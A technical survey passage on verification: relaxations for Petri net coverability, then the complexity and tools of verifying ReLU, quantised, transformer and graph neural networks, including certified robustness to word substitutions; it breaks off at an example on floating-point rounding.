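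Fraca and Haddad's algorithm solves on the order of m² linear programs for m transitions, according to *Separators in Continuous Petri Nets* (2022). QCover runs this algorithm only once, on the target. For all later checks, QCover gives the three conditions to an SMT solver as a formula over the rationals. Deciding such formulas is in NP, so the theoretical bound is worse, but the solver answers much faster after the first query. When QCover used the polynomial-time algorithm for every check, it decided 132 test cases instead of 142.

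The 176 test cases came from multi-threaded programs, Erlang programs, a medical messaging system, a bug-tracking system and other sources. Each tool had 2,000 seconds per case.

| Tool | Safe cases proved, of 115 | Unsafe cases found, of 61 | All cases, of 176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCover | 105 | 37 | 142 |
| BFC | 63 | 59 | 122 |
| Petrinizer | 95 | does not look for them | 95 |
| MIST | 35 | 39 | 74 |

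QCover proved 91% of the safe cases, compared with 83% for Petrinizer, the next best tool. On average it discarded 56% of the new markings. But the search contributed little to proving safety, because the state equation alone proved 83 of the safe cases and all three conditions together proved 101. On unsafe cases, QCover was clearly worse than BFC, whose heuristics are better suited to finding violations.

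Geffroy and colleagues proved that the search stays complete with any pruning test that accepts every reachable marking and everything smaller. The test in their tool ICover uses only the state equation, with "at least" in place of "equals". ICover also removes places that can never hold a token, and transitions that therefore can never fire. On the 143 cases that QCover solved on their machine, ICover took 5,162 seconds in total, compared with QCover's 10,318. Most of the gain came from removing places and transitions, which by itself reduced QCover's time to 6,479 seconds.

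In most cases, the simpler test discarded as many markings as QCover's. Geffroy and colleagues explain this with the theorem that, after the removals, the state equation accepts exactly the markings that the continuous net can cover or approach in the limit. The two tests differ on the net with the endless halving, but such cases seem to be rare in practice.

### Allowing negative counts

The *integer relaxation* requires transitions to fire a whole number of times but lets the number of tokens fall below zero during a run. The order of the transitions then does not matter, so only the state equation remains, with an integer x(t) for every transition. This is integer linear programming again, so the relaxation is harder to compute than the continuous one. Neither relaxation is more precise in general, as the three small nets show.

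| Net and start | Target | Real net | Integer relaxation | Continuous relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two waiting threads become active; one is waiting | one active | no | no | yes |
| of two waiting threads, one finishes; one is waiting | one finished | no | yes | no |
| one key becomes two; there are none | one key | no | yes | no |

A verifier can rule out all three targets by requiring integer amounts as well as the forward and backward conditions. Blondin and colleagues tried this in QCover but measured no overall difference in performance. Geffroy and colleagues also saw no significant improvement from integer amounts in ICover.

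Some proofs use the fact that tokens are whole at every step. Chini and Furbach (2021), in *Petri Net Invariant Synthesis*, give an example with two places that hold p and q tokens. One transition removes two tokens from the first place and one from the second, then adds one to the first and two to the second. The net starts at (3, 1), and the condition

3p + 2q ≥ 9

proves that it never reaches (0, 4), where the sum is 8. The transition lowers the sum by 1, so it could break the condition only when the sum is exactly 9. But it needs p ≥ 2 and q ≥ 1, which already gives 8, and each further token adds 3 or 2, never 1. The net's other two transitions only raise the sum. In the continuous net the condition is not an invariant, because half a token in the second place would add the missing 1. Checking whether a given inequality is an invariant of the ordinary net is coNP-complete.

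### Relaxations as distance estimates

A tool can find violations faster by searching forwards and using a relaxation to choose which marking to explore next. The shortest run in the relaxation is never longer than the shortest actual run, so its length is a lower bound on the remaining distance to the target. The A* algorithm always continues from the marking with the smallest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. With this lower bound as the estimate, the first run it finds to the target is a shortest one.

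*Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (Blondin, Haase and Offtermatt, 2020) illustrates this with a net that has two places and starts at (0, 0). One transition adds a token to the first place, another removes one from it, and a third adds a token to the second place but can fire only while the first is not empty. For the target (0, 1), the state equation gives an estimate of one step because it leaves out this requirement. After the first step, to (1, 0), the estimate rises to 2. The search then chooses (1, 1), with an estimate of 1, over (2, 0), with an estimate of 3, and reaches the target in three steps without a detour.

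Their tool, FastForward, uses the state equation with fractional amounts. The continuous relaxation gave more accurate estimates but took too long to compute. On the same 61 unsafe cases, of which QCover had found 37, FastForward was the only tool to find all violations within ten minutes per case. It also handles exact reachability, where KReach, a tool with a complete algorithm, ran out of time on every case. FastForward is not complete. It can prove a target unreachable if the relaxation rules out every marking still to be explored, but otherwise it may run forever.

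### Business processes

Workflow nets are Petri nets that describe business processes, such as the handling of an insurance claim. Each case enters as a token in a starting place and should end as a token in a final place. A net is *k-sound* if, after k cases have entered, it can still bring all k to the final place, whatever has happened so far.

A preliminary question is whether, for some k, k tokens can get from the starting place to the final place. Earlier work answered this through exact reachability, which has Ackermann-type complexity. But by the result about multiples, the answer is yes exactly when the continuous net can move one token from the starting place to the final place, which can be checked in polynomial time. The relaxation is exact here because the question already allows any multiple of the starting marking.

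The continuous net can also be used to refute the claim that a net is k-sound for every k. A net with this property must be 1-sound under continuous firing, so failing that test proves that some number of cases can get stuck. For *free-choice* nets, a common type that restricts how choices and concurrency can interact, the converse also holds, so the test is exact.

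## Neural networks computed exactly and with few bits

Many neural networks compute their output in a fixed number of steps, so one formula can describe the whole computation and a verifier needs no invariant. Over the real numbers, this formula is linear except for one bend in each unit. These bends make verification NP-complete. For the usual kind of property, rounding every value to a few bits does not make the problem harder in theory, but in practice, verifiers that assume exact arithmetic have handled far larger networks than verifiers that model the rounding.

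### Reachability in a ReLU network

A *ReLU network* consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function relu(z) = max(0, z) to the sum z. The last layer often omits relu.

A *reachability query* asks whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Linear constraints define both the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. If the answer is no, the network is safe. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs may be all images whose pixels differ from those of a given photo by at most 1/255 of the full range. An output is forbidden if a wrong class scores higher than the right one, so there is one query for each wrong class.

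A very small example has one input and two units:

f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − ½).

Here f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 − 2·½ = 0, but f(½) = ½. The property "f(x) ≤ 0" is therefore true if x is a bit, but false if x can be any real number from 0 to 1. A verifier that relaxes the bit to a real number would report the spurious counterexample x = ½.

### Fixing each unit as on or off

A unit is *on* if its sum z is at least 0, in which case relu(z) = z. It is *off* if z is at most 0, in which case relu(z) = 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can answer the query.

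Take the property f(x) ≤ ½ for real x from 0 to 1. The unit relu(x) is always on, so only relu(x − ½) leaves a choice. A violation would have to satisfy one of these:

- relu(x − ½) is off, so x ≤ ½, and the output x is greater than ½;
- relu(x − ½) is on, so x ≥ ½, and the output x − 2(x − ½) = 1 − x is greater than ½.

Neither has a solution, so the property holds. The method works for any ReLU network, but n units can have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units.

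### Bounds and branching

A verifier can avoid most of these patterns by first computing bounds. It starts from the allowed range of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each sum z. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. Each unit settled this way halves the number of remaining patterns.

For an undecided unit, the verifier replaces the bend with a linear relaxation. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe the standard one, which encloses relu(z) between two parallel lines:

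λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ λz − λl, where λ = u/(u − l).

Suppose that x may now be any real number from −1 to 1, which leaves both units of f undecided. The relaxation gives relu(x) ≤ x/2 + ½ and relu(x − ½) ≥ (x − ½)/4. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives

f(x) ≤ x/2 + ½ − (x − ½)/2 = ¾.

The ranges of the two units alone would give only f(x) ≤ 1. The lines give f(x) ≤ ¾ because they relate both units to x, so x/2 cancels. This bound is still too loose to prove that f(x) ≤ ½.

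The verifier therefore branches on relu(x − ½). If this unit is off, then x ≤ ½ and f(x) = relu(x) ≤ ½. If it is on, then x ≥ ½, so relu(x) is on too and f(x) = 1 − x ≤ ½. This one split proves the property without branching on relu(x).

This is branch and bound again, but here the splitting must end because each unit has only two states. Once every unit on a branch is fixed, no relaxation remains and linear programming gives the exact answer. The method is therefore complete, at least if the verifier computes without rounding errors.

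The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and other institutions. It computes bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, which it can do because αz is a lower bound on relu(z) for any α from 0 to 1.

### Why the bends make the problem hard

For x from 0 to 1, the network f outputs 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. A query can therefore force a real input in this range to be a bit by requiring f(x) = 0. The earlier polynomial equation x(x − 1) = 0 has the same effect, but it requires multiplying variables, while f only needs its slope to change at two points.

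With bits available, a network can encode Boolean formulas. In the problem 3SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input for each variable and combines these parts:

- For the clause "p or not q or r", it computes s = p + (1 − q) + r and then relu(s) − relu(s − 1). The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is.
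- For n clauses with results c₁, …, cₙ, it computes relu(c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)), which is 1 if all clauses are true and 0 otherwise.

The query is whether there are inputs from 0 to 1 for which f is 0 at each input and the final result is 1. Such inputs exist exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, reachability is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because an on/off pattern is a short certificate that linear programming can check. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) note in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that papers had claimed NP-completeness from 2017 on, but they credit the proof to a 2021 paper by two of the three.

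### How large the networks can be

The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

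| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU, encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
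| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units decided from the start. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

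SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds once, without branching. On malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties, only one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, but the benchmark's designers had removed the queries that basic bound propagation could prove.

The SAT ReLU networks use an encoding like the one above for 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 formulas. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution for every satisfiable formula but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable. Such a proof has to cover every pattern, whereas one good guess is enough to find a solution.

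Harder queries come from image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. In a test of 60,000 properties of six such networks, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided after spending up to 1,000 seconds on each. For the worst network, it left 14% undecided. The competition used 60 of these properties, deliberately including many that were slow or undecided, and the best tool decided 38.

### Complexity with few bits

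All these verifiers treat the network as a function over the reals, but the machine that runs it rounds. A *quantised network* rounds to few bits, which saves memory and energy. A fixed-point format stores each number as an integer to be multiplied by a fixed power of ½. In an example from *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a format with four bits, two of them after the point, stores 1.2345 as the integer 5, which stands for 5/4 = 1.25. The format also determines which inputs are possible. If the input of f has one bit after the point, ½ is a possible input and a genuine counterexample to "f(x) ≤ 0".

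Alsmann and colleagues worked out how hard reachability is under different assumptions about the arithmetic and the property. A *linear specification* describes the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs by linear constraints, as above. A *bit-level specification* treats each value as a word of bits and combines whole words with "and", "or", "not" and equality. For example, it can require the last bit of an output to be 0, which no list of linear constraints can express.

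The word width can be part of the input in two ways. If the network is already quantised, its weights are written out in the format, so wider words make the input longer. If the width is instead given as a number, alongside a network whose weights are exact fractions, a few digits can specify very wide words, with seven digits being enough for a million bits.

| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
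|---|---|---|
| exact fractions | NP-complete | not considered |
| network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| fixed-point, width given as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| floating-point, precision given as a number, exponent of constant width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| floating-point, both widths given as numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

For an already quantised network, the certificate is an input that leads to a forbidden output. A program can run the network on that input and check the result, whatever the specification. The problem stays NP-hard because the encoding of 3SAT needs only ½ and small whole numbers, which any reasonable format can represent exactly.

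It is less certain that verifying linear specifications is NP-complete when the bit width is given as a number. The proof assumes that quantising the network takes polynomial time, but ⅓ rounded to a million bits has a million digits unless the program stores it more compactly. The proof also relies on a theorem about the size of solutions to exact linear programs, without a detailed explanation of why the theorem still applies after rounding.

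### Where the PSPACE-hardness comes from

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves the hardness result in the right-hand column. The proof encodes sentences about bits that alternate "for all" and "there is". Deciding whether such sentences are true is PSPACE-complete. The encoding checks all cases at once by giving each case its own position in a very wide word.

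For example, the sentence "for every bit a there is a bit b different from a" has two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, so two-bit words are enough. The network outputs the constant word 01, which lists the values of a, and a copy of its input, which lists the chosen values of b. The bit-level specification requires the two words to differ in every position. The input 10 satisfies it, so the sentence is true.

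With k variables under "for all", there are 2ᵏ cases, so the words need 2ᵏ bits. For k = 20 that is more than a million bits, but the specification is no longer than the original sentence, and the width takes only seven digits to write. Short weights can also produce the constant words. In binary, ⅓ is 0.010101… and ⅕ is 0.00110011…, and these patterns together list all combinations of two variables.

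Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the additional hardness comes from quantisation, because satisfying their bit-level formulas alone is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues object that it comes from the richer specifications. But their own table shows that the problem remains NP-complete with bit-level specifications if the network is already quantised. The additional hardness arises only with both a bit-level specification, which checks every position with one short formula, and a width given as a number, which makes the words exponentially long. It therefore implies little about verifying an ordinary robustness property of an 8-bit network. Henzinger and colleagues note that their specifications can express more than the most common properties need.

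Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point numbers by using an automaton that reads all inputs and outputs bit by bit, as in Büchi's method for Presburger arithmetic. The automaton first guesses which units are on and how each sum will round, then tracks the carries and checks the guesses at the end. It has exponentially many states, but each has a short description, so a program can search for an accepting run without storing the whole automaton.

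Floating-point addition is difficult here because it must first align the two numbers. Adding 1.1 · 2⁰ to 1.01 · 2⁹ requires shifting one of them by nine places, and an automaton that reads both numbers together has to store the bits in between. If the exponent can have any width, the shift can be exponentially long, so storing these bits can require more than polynomial memory. A constant exponent width limits the shift. This restriction is realistic because the common formats bf16 and fp32 both use 8 exponent bits and differ only in precision. For general floating point, it is not known whether another method needs only polynomial memory or whether the problem is NEXP-hard.

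### Verifying the quantised network itself

Rounding can change whether a network is robust, so some verifiers model the quantised network directly. A typical unit computes an integer sum, divides it by a power of 2, rounds, and clamps the result between 0 and the largest value the format allows. Its graph is a staircase with up to 256 levels for 8 bits, whereas the graph of an exact ReLU unit has two linear pieces.

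Integer programming can describe this staircase exactly, with the same kind of bounds as for integer division in a program. If dividing z by 2ᵏ and rounding down gives r, then

2ᵏ·r ≤ z ≤ 2ᵏ·r + 2ᵏ − 1.

Clamping needs extra 0-1 variables to record whether r is below, above or within the range. QVIP, by Zhang and colleagues, was the first tool to verify quantised networks by integer programming. Its own encoding needs at most four constraints per unit, and it computes bounds first to remove unnecessary variables.

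Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on classifiers for small images of digits and clothes, with 4 to 10 bits per weight. It was about a hundred times as fast as the best earlier verifier for such networks and could handle changes of up to 30 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. The networks had only 64 to 100 hidden units, since their total of 858 to 894 units includes the 784 input pixels and 10 outputs. They also found that networks with more bits could be much more robust even when their accuracy was about the same.

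Henzinger and colleagues used bit-vectors instead. Their method represents each value as a fixed-width word and passes the whole network to an SMT solver, which can translate it into a Boolean formula. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, it settled all 99 queries that let each pixel change by 1 level, and 54 of 97 that allowed changes of up to 4 levels. The previous encoding, with the same underlying SAT solver, had settled 92 of the first group and 1 of the second. Counting only queries that finished, the median time on digit images fell from 2,798 seconds to 5.

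Most of this gain came from bounds. If the bounds show that a unit can never reach one of its limits, the encoding can leave out that case. The method settled 318 queries about digits with all improvements, and 107 without the analysis that computes the bounds.

According to Debbas and colleagues, exact methods for quantised networks still take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Their own method gives up completeness and uses parallel lines to bound the staircase graph of rounding. If z stays within the clamping limits, for example, rounding to the nearest integer gives a result between z − ½ and z + ½. They treat rounding and clamping as a single operation because relaxing each separately would give looser bounds.

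They use these bounds to derive a limit on how far the quantised network's output can be from the exact network's. On the ACAS Xu networks, for the two smallest input regions, the more precise version of their method gave bounds 70% to 85% narrower than an earlier method and took 65% to 80% less time. On larger regions, the earlier method gave narrower bounds. A simpler version of their method was on average nearly 300 times as fast as the earlier method.

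*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encodes the staircase more compactly, using only ⌈log₂ κ⌉ two-valued variables for a unit with κ levels, so 256 levels need 8. The encoding is meant for Ising solvers, which search for the lowest energy of a system of many such variables.

VNN-COMP 2026 included one benchmark with *binarised* networks, which are quantised so heavily that their weights can only be 1 or −1. The three networks recognise traffic signs and have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. In two of them, a few thousand of the parameters are real numbers. With 480 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved a network safe on any query. The other nine queries remain undecided, so the tools may have missed proofs, or there may have been few true properties to prove.

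## Neural networks whose inputs are words or categories

A word can only be replaced by another word, not changed slightly like the brightness of a pixel. But a network represents each word as a vector, called its embedding, so we can enclose the vectors of all permitted sentences in a region and bound the network's output over it, as for images. This has worked for small networks with substitutions drawn from synonym lists. For large language models, the available certificates are mostly statistical. If the text can have any length, verification may even be undecidable, depending on the network's numerical precision.

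### Boxes and hulls around words

Suppose a classifier should give a film review the same label when someone replaces words with synonyms. If a ten-word sentence has five choices at every position, including the original word, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. A computer can test them all, but this soon becomes impossible as texts get longer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per review in the IMDB collection, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

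They cover these versions with a box. At each position, each coordinate can take any value between its smallest and largest values among the permitted words. With 300 coordinates per word, a ten-word sentence needs only 3,000 intervals. Every permitted sentence is a point in the box, so if the network classifies the whole box correctly, it classifies all 9,765,625 sentences correctly.

The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, and these can be spurious counterexamples. For example, if each word's vector has only one coordinate, with "film" at 0 and "movie" at 1, then the small network f from the previous section satisfies f(x) ≤ 0 at both words but not at ½, which doesn't represent a word.

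With more coordinates, a box also has unnecessary corners. If "film" is at (0, 0) and "movie" is at (1, 1), the score x₁ − x₂ is 0 for both words but 1 at the corner (1, 0). The convex hull of the two words is the line segment between them, where the score is 0 everywhere. For a linear score, the hull is always exact, by the same averaging argument as for the integer hull. The later layers of a network are not linear, so the hull can still cause spurious counterexamples.

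Boxes are especially loose if an attacker may change only a few words. With at most three changes to the ten-word sentence, only 8,441 versions remain, but the box still includes those where all ten words change. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* therefore uses a smaller cover. Let x₀ be the original sentence. With four alternatives at each of ten positions, 40 sentences p differ from x₀ in exactly one word. The cover is the convex hull of x₀ and the 40 points

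x₀ + 3(p − x₀),

each of which triples the change from x₀ to p. A sentence that combines the changes of p₁, p₂ and p₃ is the average of their three tripled points, so it lies in the hull. If there are fewer changes, x₀ takes the remaining weight. The verifier passes these 41 points through the first layer, records the smallest and largest value of each unit, and continues with intervals. The disadvantage is that a tripled point may lie far from the vector of any word.

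### The first certified classifiers

Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. A language model then removed substitutes that made the text much less likely. Even with these limits, a single synonym could mislead an ordinary classifier. The classifier rated a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

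Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group that contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This is because each word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, which would also have to share the vector.

Jia and colleagues trained their networks to be easy to certify by minimising a mixture of the usual error and an upper bound on the worst error in the box. The table gives the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful substitutions.

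| Training | Still correct after the attack | Certified correct for all substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| with randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| with the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews on which a network is truly robust lies between the values in the two columns. For the third network this range is narrow, but for the second the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

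The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. It also depended on a step in which the network transformed the word vectors to bring synonyms closer together before the verifier computed the boxes. Without this step, the verifier certified at most 52.2% of reviews for any convolutional network. The certificates cover only the listed substitutes, so inserting or deleting a word can still change the network's prediction.

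### Deeper networks

These bounds do not work for large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a language model with many layers, and got no usable result because the intervals widen exponentially with depth.

Another approach limits how quickly the output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains networks to keep such limits, called growth bounds, small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound how quickly the slope itself changes. In one dimension, a bound of this kind looks like

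|f(x + h) − f(x)| ≤ |f′(x)|·|h| + ½·B·h²,

where B is the largest size of the second derivative in the region. If the slope is small at the original word, a large slope elsewhere matters less. The combined method improved certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods, with competitive accuracy on unaltered text.

According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), there has been little work so far on verifying transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

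### Certificates from random masking

*Randomised smoothing* lets a verifier avoid word vectors by changing how the classifier decides. It runs a network on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The certificate is based on how many votes an attacker can influence.

Suppose a ten-word sentence is copied once for every way of keeping two words and masking the other eight. This gives 45 copies, and the network classifies 41 of them correctly. If an attacker changes two words, 28 copies mask both of them and so stay the same. At most 17 correct votes can flip, which leaves at least 24 of 45, still a majority. If the attacker changes three words, as many as 24 votes could flip, so the certificate covers only two changes.

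The new words can be anything, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, these 45 runs prove that the vote is correct for more than 100 billion sentences. The proof uses no synonym list, no information about the inside of the network, and no points between words.

Longer texts have too many copies to check. If we keep 20 words of a 200-word review, there are about 10²⁷ copies, so we have to estimate from a sample what share of them give the correct class. Suppose 950 of 1,000 random copies do. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the true share were 89.1% or less, the chance of a sample this good would be at most 0.1%. Changing four words affects 34.6% of all copies, which would leave at least 54.5% correct. Changing five affects 41.3%, which could leave less than half correct.

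This guarantee is weaker than a proof about the original network in two ways. First, the sample may be unrepresentative, so a few certificates out of many can be false. Second, even a true certificate covers only the majority vote. The network's classification may still change when its input is the full review, so the operator has to deploy the vote, which takes many runs of the network for each answer. If the deployed vote also relies on a sample, it can occasionally return the wrong class by chance.

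Smoothing can also replace words at random instead of masking them. If a word and its substitute each have five synonyms and share four of them, then four fifths of the random copies have the same distribution before and after the attack, so the share of correct votes falls by at most 20 percentage points. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that such a method works with any model. However, according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, one such method, SAFER, lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82% because its random replacements connect many unrelated words. The paper's own smoothing method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method.

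*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models, including ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights are not public and which was already several generations old. It used 1,000 altered copies of each of 2,000 examples, or two million model runs per dataset.

### Transformers and texts of any length

The certificates so far concern variations of one given text. A stronger property would cover all texts, for example "the network accepts a file only if a value immediately follows every key". Verifying this property means determining whether the network accepts any file that has a key without a value immediately after it. The simplest question of this kind is whether a transformer accepts any text at all. If no algorithm can answer that, none can verify properties like the one about keys.

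The answer depends on the transformer's *attention*. At each position, attention computes a score for every position in the text, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. In practice the weights come from *softmax*, which makes them proportional to e raised to the score. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that theorists often use hard attention instead because the exponentials are difficult to analyse. *Unique* hard attention gives all the weight to one position with the highest score, and *average* hard attention divides it equally among all positions that tie for the highest score.

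| Attention | Numbers | Text length | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| average hard, with detailed position data | exact, or bits growing with the logarithm of the length | any | undecidable |
| softmax, two layers, no position data | exact, or bits growing with the logarithm of the length | any | undecidable |
| softmax, one layer, no position data | exact | any | open |
| softmax or average hard, with repeating position data | fixed width | any | decidable, in NEXP |
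| unique hard, able to look only at earlier or later positions | exact or fixed width | any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| average hard, with detailed position data | exact | at most n | NP-complete, or NEXP-complete if n is written in digits |

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, used a tiling puzzle to prove the undecidability for average hard attention. The player fills a triangle of some size with tiles, following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Successive rows can represent successive states of a program, so no algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether a solution exists. A text can list the tiles row by row. To compare a tile in row i with its neighbour in the next row, counting rows from 0, the transformer has to attend to the position i + 1 places ahead. It can do this because the vector at each position contains the position's number.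 It can therefore accept exactly the texts that list a correct solution.

Their result left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled it for two layers using Hilbert's tenth problem, with letters as counters. An example of how attention can multiply starts with a text that contains #a copies of the letter a, #b of b and #c of c, followed by an end marker. Its total length is n.

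- The first layer gives every position the same weight, so each position learns the shares #b/n and #c/n.
- A few ReLU units keep #b/n where the letter is a and replace it with 0 elsewhere. They also keep #c/n only at the end marker.
- The second layer averages again, which gives #a·#b/n² and #c/n².

These two numbers are equal exactly when #a·#b = #c. For "aabbbcccccc", n is 12 and both numbers are 6/144. Any polynomial equation breaks down into additions and multiplications of this kind, so a transformer can accept exactly the texts whose letter counts solve the equation. An algorithm that could tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

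For a text of length n, the construction has to distinguish fractions that differ by 1/n². The number of bits this requires grows only with the logarithm of n, but any fixed number of bits is too few for a long enough text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that if a transformer uses fixed-width numbers, any very long text it accepts contains a stretch that can be deleted without changing the output. If the transformer accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so an algorithm can stop searching at that length. This argument assumes that the position data repeat after a certain distance. If they need not repeat, whether the transformer accepts any text is still decidable, but the problem is NEXP-hard.

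A different kind of attention makes the search longer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique hard attention that considers only earlier positions and can choose the nearest match. A transformer with this attention can check that a text contains a list of binary numbers, each 1 larger than the last, and can use such lists to enforce extremely long computations. If its size is polynomial in k, the shortest text it accepts can have at least 2^(2ᵏ) symbols, which is more than 10¹⁹ for k = 6. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, like coverability in Petri nets, even if all the transformer's numbers are fixed-width integers.

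Tests on short texts can reveal little about how a transformer handles longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer with p-bit precision that accepts only texts of 2ᵖ or more symbols. With 16 bits, it would reject every text of fewer than 65,536 symbols.

In practice, language models use fixed-width numbers and have a maximum text length, so the question is decidable. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 words, too many to check one by one. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that even with a limit on length, showing that a transformer never produces a forbidden output is coNP-complete. This holds even for transformers with only two layers and a small fixed vocabulary. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that transformers remain largely out of reach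 of current verification tools.

### Networks that read graphs

A *graph neural network* takes as input a graph, such as a power grid, made up of nodes and the connections between them. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In each layer, the network adds up the lists of each node's neighbours and passes the sum, together with the node's own list, through a small ReLU network. The output classifies either one node or the whole graph.

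Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, assumed exact arithmetic. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether some graph leads to a given output when the output describes the whole graph and graphs can be any size. Verification is possible when the output describes a single node and the number of neighbours per node is limited. For example, with two layers and at most three neighbours per node, the output depends on at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. These can be connected in only finitely many ways, and for each of them the computation is an ordinary ReLU network. Sälzer and Lange left open the cases between these two.

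Verification becomes decidable when numbers have fixed width, even if a node can have any number of neighbours. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, proved this for networks in which each node receives data only from its neighbours. Many networks also give every node a sum over the whole graph, a step called *global readout*. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, showed that this step raises the complexity of finding a violation to NEXP-complete. One of their example properties is that the network classifies every power plant with more than a thousand users as essential.

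Verification does not always require fixed-width arithmetic. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) translates some graph networks into a logic that counts neighbours using the linear constraints of Presburger arithmetic. Chernobrovkin and colleagues also found a case with unlimited integers that is NEXP-complete, provided that a truncated ReLU bounds each unit's output.

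If we limit the number of nodes in the graph, the search for a violation in a quantised network is only NP-complete, even with global readout. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this case. A search that finds no violation proves the property only for graphs up to the chosen size.

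## Proofs over the reals and the arithmetic of the deployed machine

A proof that a property holds for all real numbers also covers the integers, but it does not cover machine numbers, because a machine rounds the results of its operations. A property can therefore hold for the exact calculation and fail in the program that runs. A verifier can account for rounding by modelling the machine's arithmetic directly, or by proving a stronger property over the reals that allows for rounding errors.

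### Operations that round

Take the formula

for all x and y: (x + y) − x = y.

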